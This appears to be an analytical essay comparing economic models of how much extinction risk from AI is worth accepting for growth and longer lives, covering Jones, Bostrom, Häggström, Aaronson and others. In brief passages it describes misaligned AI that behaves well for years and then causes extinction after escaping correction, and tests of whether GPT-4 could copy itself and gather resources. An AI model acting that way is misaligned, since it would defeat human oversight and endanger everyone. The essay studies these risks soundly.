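Infinite consumption adds one unit of utility to a year already worth 6, while an extra year of life adds at least 6. Jones supposes that an AI able to produce 10% growth might also cut the mortality rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. That would raise welfare to 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115, or about 458, and the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

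Leaving consumption out altogether makes the reason clearer. If every year of life has the same utility, the value of the future is proportional to 1 ÷ (r + m). With 1% discounting, halving mortality gives a cutoff of:

1 − (1% + 0.5%) ÷ (1% + 1%) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%

This simplified illustration is not one of Jones's own results, but it accounts for most of his 29%. The same calculation applies to a person who cares only about her own life and discounts her future by 1% a year. Notes on Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series, describe the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

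The 2023 paper gives these cutoffs:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the SIEPR article, Jones uses rounded figures, saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to "25 percent or even more". The article describes this as the risk "people" would accept, but it also reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

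Risk aversion strongly affects the acceptable risk when AI's only benefit is higher consumption. With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Once AI also halves mortality, raising risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 3 barely changes the cutoff, because the mortality gain alone justifies a risk of about 25%. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a LessWrong post, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives cutoffs of 10% for growth alone and 34% for growth with half the mortality.

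The value of life has a similar effect. If a year of life were worth 12 years' consumption instead of 6, the cutoff for growth alone would fall from 4.9% to 2.6% when γ is 2. With the fall in mortality included, it would fall only from 29% to 27%. The dollar value placed on a life would therefore make little difference to how much extinction risk is acceptable in exchange for longer lives.

The size of the mortality gain matters much more, and Jones's assumption about it is very generous. He motivates it with cures for cancer and heart disease, but halving mortality doubles life expectancy only if people face the same risk of death at every age. Economists call this assumption of constant risk "perpetual youth", and *The Paradox of Doom* describes it as elegant but not fully realistic. Ending cancer, heart disease and stroke would add only about six years to a newborn Japanese boy's life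 expectancy. With that gain, the simplified formula would give a cutoff of about 4%, not 25%. A cutoff of 25% or more requires AI to slow ageing, not just cure the major diseases.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's result similarly, saying that explosive growth is worth the danger only if people have nearly logarithmic utility or expect to live much longer. It also objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm humans. This objection concerns the probability of catastrophe. A tiny probability would make the planner more likely to go ahead, but it wouldn't change the cutoff.

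### Discounting and future generations

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. The table shows the results of his formulas at different values of r, the discount rate minus the birth rate. The middle column uses a γ of 2, and the last column leaves out consumption.

| Discount rate minus birth rate | Cutoff if AI brings infinite consumption but no fall in mortality | Cutoff if AI halves mortality and consumption is ignored |
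|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 25% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 50% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

With less discounting, extinction destroys more value, which lowers the figures in the middle column. But each extra year of life also counts for more, and in the last column this second effect outweighs the first. Jones's full model, which also includes infinite consumption, gives 91.2% in the final row.

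That extreme figure partly reflects population growth. The birth rate is fixed in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones addresses this with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 50%. The life-year formula gives the same answer for doubling remaining life.

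Both versions compare AI now with no AI ever. If the same fall in mortality would instead come ten years later without any danger, the simplified model gives a cutoff of between 4% and 5% at every discount rate in the table. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, the cutoff would be close to zero, because a ten-year delay would shorten the lives of a few generations at most, while extinction would prevent every later life. Caring about future generations therefore supports a large gamble only if they would otherwise never get the cures.

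harsimony objects that AI could change the birth rate too. If it raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner would accept a 52% risk, compared with 30% in the original model. Fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which makes no sense. harsimony therefore tried giving less weight to each addition to the population. A logarithmic version gave 36%, and a more cautious one gave 8%.

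The 36% figure is unreliable because harsimony set today's population at 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the calculation gives a world with today's population no more value than an empty one. Using the real number of people would make the planner much more cautious, as it does in the version that gives 8%.

The post also raises a problem that remains whatever weights are chosen. Jones's cutoffs apply to a single decision, but the risk compounds if a society accepts it repeatedly. A society that accepts a 30% risk once has a 70% chance of surviving, but its chance falls to 17% if it accepts the same risk at five successive turning points.

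### Why a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as one death in ten

Jones's planner adds up expected utility, so a risk that everyone shares is no worse than separate risks of the same size. If 100 people each have a utility of 6, the certain death of ten lowers the expected total from 600 to 540, and so does a 10% chance that all 100 die. Jones points out that the two cases are also the same for each individual, who has a 10% chance of dying in both. This is what he means by saying that mortality and extinction are "in the same units".

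He also acknowledges that many people would not treat the two as equal, and that a planner who agreed with them might choose lower cutoffs. One reason to treat them differently is that a population can recover. In Jones's model, births are a fixed percentage of the people alive, so a population that loses a tenth of its members permanently remains a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the survivors had more children and made up the numbers, the loss would be temporary, unlike extinction.

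*The Economics of p(doom)* adds an evolutionary argument. Having children is a hedge against one's own death but not against the end of the species. A group that loses a tenth of its members in each generation may last indefinitely if the rest have enough children, whereas a group with a 10% chance of dying out in each generation has only a 35% chance of lasting for ten. Evolution should therefore favour a stronger aversion to shared risks than to individual ones. This may explain why people feel differently about the two kinds of risk, but it doesn't settle whether a planner should treat them differently.

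### Why a similar model gives much lower figures

Growiec and Prettner also calculate the extinction risk that a planner would accept for faster growth. In one of their central cases, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.) With a risk aversion of 2, the maximum is about one in 87,000.

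Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level at which life has no value in their model. Their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, which suggests they entered yearly consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar. People that far above subsistence have almost reached the ceiling on utility, so they would gain almost nothing from growth. The table shows the value of a year of life implied by this starting level, and what the same calculation would give with Jones's value of six.

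| Risk aversion | Risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life would be worth over $2 billion, about 9,000 times Jones's figure. Their very low numbers are therefore weak evidence against his. They also leave out any gain in life expectancy, so their numbers don't show how much risk cures would justify.

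Two of Growiec and Prettner's other points do apply to Jones. First, both models use a single number for people's willingness to let consumption vary over time and for humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and Growiec and Prettner see no clear reason why these should match. Second, an AI might serve people well for decades and then cause their extinction because nobody could correct its goals. Jones's model leaves this possibility out because its single risk comes at the start. With a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 1.2% chance of such an extinction after 50 years, about four times the figure for an immediate one.

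### When waiting could make the AI safer

Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and to apply his cutoffs only then. His 2025 paper on spending found that investing at least 1% of GDP a year in reducing the risk was worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even with no weight on future generations. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the benefits may arrive slowly, because tasks that machines cannot yet do will hold back the rest of the economy. The harm could come sooner, since someone could use AI to attack a single weak point such as a virology laboratory. If mortality did not halve until 20 years after the planner took the risk, the acceptable risk in the simplified case would fall from 25% to 18%.

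Houlden calculated the effect of a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, because it delayed growth. In the most favourable case it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. He also worked out the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which pausing was worthwhile. None of these calculations includes longer lives from AI, so they omit the people who would die during a pause and might otherwise have been cured.

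*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how much a delay could improve safety. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, and uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Devoting more computing power to safety research, and allowing up to a year's delay, lowers the risk to 8% if that research is productive enough. Under this approach, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

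Gan doesn't judge whether 8% would be acceptable. Jones's cutoffs for a γ of 2 suggest it would be if AI also doubled life expectancy, but not if AI brought only growth. The 75% would be too high in either case. Gan also discusses a proposal to cap each company's risk at 1% a month. At that rate, the total risk from one company would pass 4.9% after five months and 29% in under three years.

How long to wait also depends on whose survival matters to the person deciding. Suppose safety work reduces the AI's one-off risk by about 10% a year, and a safe AI would remove all other risks of death. Let k be the yearly risk from those other causes and s the yearly rate at which the AI becomes safer. Waiting is worthwhile until the AI's risk falls to:

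k ÷ (k + s)

Someone who wants humanity to survive, and who puts the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year, should wait until the risk of extinction from AI is about 1%. Someone who cares only about her own survival, and has a 1% chance of dying each year, should go ahead when that risk is about 9%.

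## Nick Bostrom's surgery argument and its critics

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also concluded that selfish people should accept more risk from AI than humanity as a whole should, and found this worrying. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) In that model, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble even for humanity.

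In a 2026 paper, Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on extinction risk, asks when the world should launch superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in almost every field) if it counts everyone now alive but nobody born later. This position lies between self-interest and concern for humanity's survival.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months without an operation. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban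 on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The arithmetic in the comparison is sound. If the patient has six months left and a successful operation would give her 17.5 years, her remaining life grows 35-fold, the same ratio Bostrom uses for humanity. But most people now alive can wait ten years for a better surgeon, unlike a patient with six months left. Bostrom knows this, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

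This person-affecting view considers only people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He had planned to analyse the same question with future generations included, but put this off and warned that he might never do it. He has since said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, which makes its implications worth knowing.

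### The calculation behind 97%

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. For life with it, he starts from healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, of whom about 0.05% to 0.08% die each year. If rejuvenation kept everyone's mortality rate at 0.07%, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

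(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

At a 97% risk of extinction, people would have an average of 42 years left (0.03 × 1,400), two more than without AI. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence made life twice as good but added only 20 years, the limit would be 67%.

When a critic took this to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that. The model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It does not account for who gains and who loses, or whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. Bostrom's heading for the table of these limits, "Acceptable AI-risk", invited the misreading. He also states his conclusion more strongly in one copy of the paper than in another, though both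 are labelled "version 1.0". In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the copy posted online as a forum article, he calls this only "plausible".

### Waiting for a safer AI

The first of the later models lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly mortality rate now (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining years are:

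E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term counts the years she lives before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of being alive at the launch by her chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

This is the earlier rule for a person who cares only about her own survival, adjusted for the deaths that would still occur after a successful launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives 18.6% as the risk at which to launch. Reaching that level takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%. If the risk starts at 5%, the world should launch at once.

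The best wait is short when research reduces the risk very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when research reduces it very slowly, because waiting achieves little. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year, but zero if it removes only 1% of the risk a year. A long wait is best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the starting risk is 99% and research removes 1% of the risk a year, the best wait is 35.5 years.

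Some readers complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure and that a million would have made the model recommend launching at once. This is true of the simple calculation, where the limit would rise from 97% to almost 100%, but not of the timing model. There, starting from a 50% risk with 10% progress, the best wait falls only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once life after the launch is very long, the decision depends on whether a person is more likely to die while waiting or because the launch goes wrong.

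The model's more serious fault is that it overstates the danger of waiting. Like the calculation of a ten-year wait for cures, it assumes a constant mortality rate of 2.5%, about three times the world's actual death rate. With the actual rate of 0.76%, the launch should come when the risk falls to about 6%, not 18.6%, and the wait from a 50% risk grows to 20 years. The best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The later models use the same 2.5%, so their waits are probably also too short.

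### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications cumulatively. The table shows how each changes the best wait in four cases. A risk that "falls 10% a year" is 10% smaller each year than the year before.

| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 1% a year | Risk stays at 50% |
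|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years | No wait |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years | Never launch |
| Also life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years | No wait |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years | No wait |

**Discounting.** The discount rate again reflects only impatience. At 3% a year, and with Bostrom's constant mortality rates, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value, and an expected 40 years are worth 18. Discounting therefore removes most of the gain from launching, and the break-even extinction probability for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. As a result, a permanent 50% risk that was worth taking without discounting is never worth taking at this rate.

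If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people lose more with each year of waiting. But this effect is limited. With 3% discounting and 10% progress, the launch should come when the risk falls to 15% if quality of life doesn't change, and 25% if life becomes twice as good. Even if life became a million times better, the threshold would be only 34%, because people have to survive the launch to reach that life.

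A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, which then brings the launch forward instead of delaying it. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries, which is a reason to delay, but she also wants the better life to start soon, and this matters more the better that life is.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by giving each additional quality-adjusted year of life less value than the one before, using the kind of utility function that Jones applies to consumption. He sets risk aversion at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. If lifespans are fixed, this lowers the break-even risk of death from 50% to 40% for doubling one's remaining years, but only from 97% to 93% for extending them from 40 to 1,400.

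That adjustment is mild and rests on a large extrapolation. Health economists study choices about lives of ordinary length, and someone who values a tenth extra decade almost as much as the ninth may feel differently about a tenth extra century.

In this last model, the speed of research affects the risk at launch much more than the starting risk does. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the risk at launch is 18% to 22% for any starting risk from 20% to 99%. If research halves the risk every year, the risk at launch is about 4%.

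### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that research makes steady progress and that the AI could be launched today. Bostrom next separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the pause, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his main example, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

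If the system already exists, these rates would cut a 20% risk to 14% in the first 3.6 months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when research slows down in Bostrom's schedule. He gives reasons for the schedule but no measurements, so the advice to pause for about a year is no more reliable than his guess about how long the burst would last. With a starting risk of 50%, a longer burst would justify a longer pause.

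The schedule also gives a reason to hurry before the pause. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research removes 5% of it a year until then. Under Bostrom's model, if the world could skip those five years, it should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years early. If the risk starts at 80%, it should use the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should reach superintelligence quickly and then take care in launching it.

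Another version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Nobody knows that risk in advance, so the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. Testing raises expected utility by less than 4% in every scenario, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

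Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, too short for a pause of 1.3 years. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

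### Giving priority to the worse off

All these calculations concern an average person. But someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would easily survive, and someone with a miserable life loses less if the launch goes wrong. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, should therefore prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom argues this but doesn't calculate how much earlier.

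Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although the difference is smaller than in life expectancy at birth. This is his reply to the suggestion that poor countries might favour waiting because their populations are young.

It is less obvious whether an old person is worse off than a young one, since she has fewer years left but has already had more. To test the idea that past years weaken a person's claim to treatment, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of medicine, which would let either live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

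Bostrom's conclusion would change most under a view he calls the "full cup", on which a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. Superintelligence would then offer much less, most of the danger would fall on the young, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, suggesting that long lives seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who found that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

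Those answers are good evidence that very old people want to go on living. But they suggest that these patients did not think life in excellent health would be close to twice as good as the life they had. If Bostrom wants to assume that quality of life doubles after the launch, most of the improvement has to come from something other than health.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, but he finds the paper's case for hurrying abhorrent. He objects first to counting only people alive today. He calls the passage that leaves future generations for later analysis a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the conclusion by calling it only a calculation. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when misaligned AI might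 destroy everything before the later analysis appears.

When other readers made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that several of his earlier papers had worked out the consequences of counting all future generations, which is even further from how governments behave. He thinks philosophers should be free to study one moral view at a time. This is a fair defence of writing the paper. But a slogan such as "swift to harbor" is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it, so the defence doesn't fully answer Häggström's fear that politicians and company heads will take the paper's results literally.

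Häggström also notes that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. The paper does so only in the model without discounting, and only if waiting makes the AI no safer. With a 3% discount rate, it recommends never launching in the same case.

His second objection is that people want things other than their own future wellbeing. He predicts that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse she would take to live to 1,000, would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. He offers no survey to support this. Nearly all of Thompson's arthritis patients could name a risk of death they would take for a cure, though they were risking only their own lives.

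Häggström, who wrote about informed consent in a 2025 paper, also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection would hold even if all Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a surgeon who has correctly calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

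### Killing most people to prolong a few lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. A critic illustrated the implication with a procedure that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is still 42 years per person, so the simple model favours the procedure, though most people would find it monstrous. Yet about 250 million people would survive it and could have children, whereas the gamble Bostrom considers would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore think the gamble is worse.

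Bostrom replied that he does not consider a 97% risk acceptable. He also argued that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. He added that a lottery treats people equally beforehand but leaves some dead and others with enormously long lives, an outcome that people who care about equality will dislike.

The critic answered that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of it a year, the best time to launch under the model that counts only length of life is when the risk is still 32%. By the same reasoning, killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest would be equally acceptable. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is less helpful to him than it may seem, because people who launch a superintelligence with a known 32% risk are doing more than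 letting something happen. His point about equality is stronger, but it explains only why the lottery is bad, not why the gamble would be any better.

Unequal access to long life would cause a similar problem. Suppose a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left everyone else with 40. The average would be 176 years and the break-even extinction probability would still be 77%, although nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any years. Some readers also objected that AI could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude. The simple formula omits such outcomes, and including them would lower the break-even probability.

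### What people want besides more years

Many existing people care about their children's lives and about whether the world goes on after they die. Bostrom does consider love within families. A grandmother might want a later launch than would be best for her, because her grandchildren have more years to lose, while they might want an earlier launch for her sake. He concludes that these effects roughly cancel out.

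Concerns for others may cancel out when they come from love between people now alive, but nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom replied that this wish belongs in a separate analysis that counts future generations. Critics objected that existing people hold this wish, so a view meant to serve existing people should include it.

The two sides also disagreed about how strongly people wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom argued that governments spend far less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on services for current citizens, and leave their debts to later generations. One of his defenders added that birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Their argument is stronger, because even a weak wish can change the answer.

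One critic tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, purely self-interested people would wait about nine years and launch at a 32% risk. Under Bostrom's formula, people willing to make the sacrifice could wait almost 22 years, until the risk is 16%. Their life expectancy would be 696 years instead of 774.

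### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison would be much weaker if medicine could stop ageing without superintelligence, because the patient would no longer be dying. Bostrom accepts this. He imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since that delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now.

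He also calculates the best pause if mortality fell to the 1-in-1,400 level as soon as superintelligence became possible but before anyone launched it. In his main example, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80%. These increases are fairly modest because he discounts future years by 3%. At 1.5%, the two pauses are 14.9 and 33.8 years.

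A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could change his conclusions. This probability greatly affects the simple calculation. If people now alive have a one-in-ten chance of getting the 1,400 years safely from ordinary medicine, their life expectancy without superintelligence rises from 40 to 176 years, and the break-even extinction probability falls from 97% to 87%. With an even chance, the break-even probability falls to 49%.

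Bostrom replied without giving a probability. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. That possibility is an equally good reason to build the medical tools first and see how much they achieve.

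## Personal limits, and deaths that everyone shares

Jones and Bostrom calculate acceptable risk from assumptions about income, mortality and the value of extra years. A person can also simply state a limit, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post in which he also coined a term for the idea. He was then working on AI safety at OpenAI.

### The Faust parameter

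Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. His examples include the great unsolved problems of mathematics, the quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang and the nature of consciousness. He wrote that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. He would not want the answers if everyone died immediately afterwards.

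This bargain offers knowledge but no medicine. Someone with cancer may care little about quantum gravity and a great deal about a cure, so her limit for one is a poor guide to her limit for the other. For people with 40 years left, about ten extra months of life each would offset a 2% risk of extinction. Aaronson therefore values the answers at roughly ten months of everyone's life if the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of people now alive, and at more if anything else is lost.

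Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he hadn't estimated it, and then put the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He thought it was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

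The two figures match by coincidence and may refer to different events. His forecast is about extinction, while his limit is about "existential catastrophe". He seems to use that term more broadly, since he imagines survivors around a fire arguing over how much AI was to blame. If the two events are the same, his forecast equals his limit, and whether to proceed depends on the chance that AI saves humanity. One reader of the first post thought the risk could not reasonably be below 30%, in which case a 2% limit is a reason to stop.

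Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more loosely, to mean whatever probability of human extinction from AI a person finds acceptable. He attributes Aaronson's 2% to the hope that AI will protect us from other disasters. Aaronson does express that hope, but his definition mentions only answers to questions. Häggström's version is closer to what a government has to decide, but it leaves out what people get in return for the risk, and a maximum acceptable risk means little without that.

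### Jumping the bridge

Häggström opens his paper with a smaller gamble. A passenger is in a taxi with her two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had not yet released GPT-5 when Häggström was writing. He sees three main differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly higher, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

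The passenger is surely right to refuse, but we can infer little about cures from her refusal. If everyone in the car has 40 years left, five more minutes of life justifies a risk of about 1 in 4 million, and the driver's offer is some 40,000 times riskier than that. A 1% risk would break even if the jump gained each of them about five months. If the taxi were taking a dying child to hospital, the passenger might agree to the jump.

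Higher stakes do not always favour restraint, because the benefits of AI may grow along with the possible harm. Häggström says that the harm outweighs the benefit by many orders of magnitude, which is plausible for one release of a chatbot. But a complete cure for cancer would give each person three extra years, compared with the 40 lost to extinction. The harm is then about 13 times the benefit, unless future generations count as well.

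He does not name his own limit, but it is far above 1 in 10^30, a risk he thinks he exceeds whenever he crosses a street, and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts at 10% or more. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. About 8,000 people die of all causes in a little over an hour, so a product that brought important cures forward by a few days could offset those expected deaths.

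Häggström is unwilling to forbid such a risk on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses soon gives absurd results. On some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could ever live, even a 1 in 10^30 risk of extinction means trillions of expected deaths, so the same calculation would rule out even crossing a street.

A limit is also hard to apply when nobody can measure the risk. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project thought it very unlikely that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and it also called for more research. The physicists tested their bomb and OpenAI released its model. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release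 a system.

### Spending the same 2% again and again

If Altman accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could by the same reasoning accept another 2% for GPT-6 and another 2% for GPT-7, while his competitors do the same for their own models. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2% each, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases and a 49% chance of surviving 35. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases within 2% would mean limiting each to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

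These figures assume the releases are independent, which may not be true. The 2% might mostly reflect doubt about whether this whole type of AI is dangerous. In that case, a few harmless releases would be good evidence that the next one is safe, and the risks would add up more slowly. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the safety of weak models is limited evidence about strong ones. A dangerous model might also behave well for years before doing harm.

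Häggström's warning applies more to careless uses of the Faust parameter than to Aaronson's definition, which sets one limit for one complete set of answers. If it takes 35 models to find all the answers, the 2% limit applies to the combined risk of all 35, and the same is true of cures. A company could justify another 2% risk for each model only if each one brought a new benefit worth that risk, such as another ten months of life for everyone.

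### A bettor who stakes everything

Scott Alexander made a related objection in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering another part of Aaronson's first post, where Aaronson compared fear of AI with the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson blames that campaign for the world's continued reliance on fossil fuels, and so for much of climate change. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but thinks AI is a different kind of bet.

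He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time. Each day she may stake any amount, double or nothing. If she stakes everything every time, her money grows by 50% a day on average, to about $7,600 after five days, but she has a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, a formula from finance for choosing the size of a bet, she would stake half her money each time. Her average after five days would then be about $3,050, but the most likely result would be $2,531 and she would never go broke.

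Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets as long as a loss leaves something to bet with. If the world tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people die in accidents and everyone else becomes much better off. If it tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten go well and bring extraordinary abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

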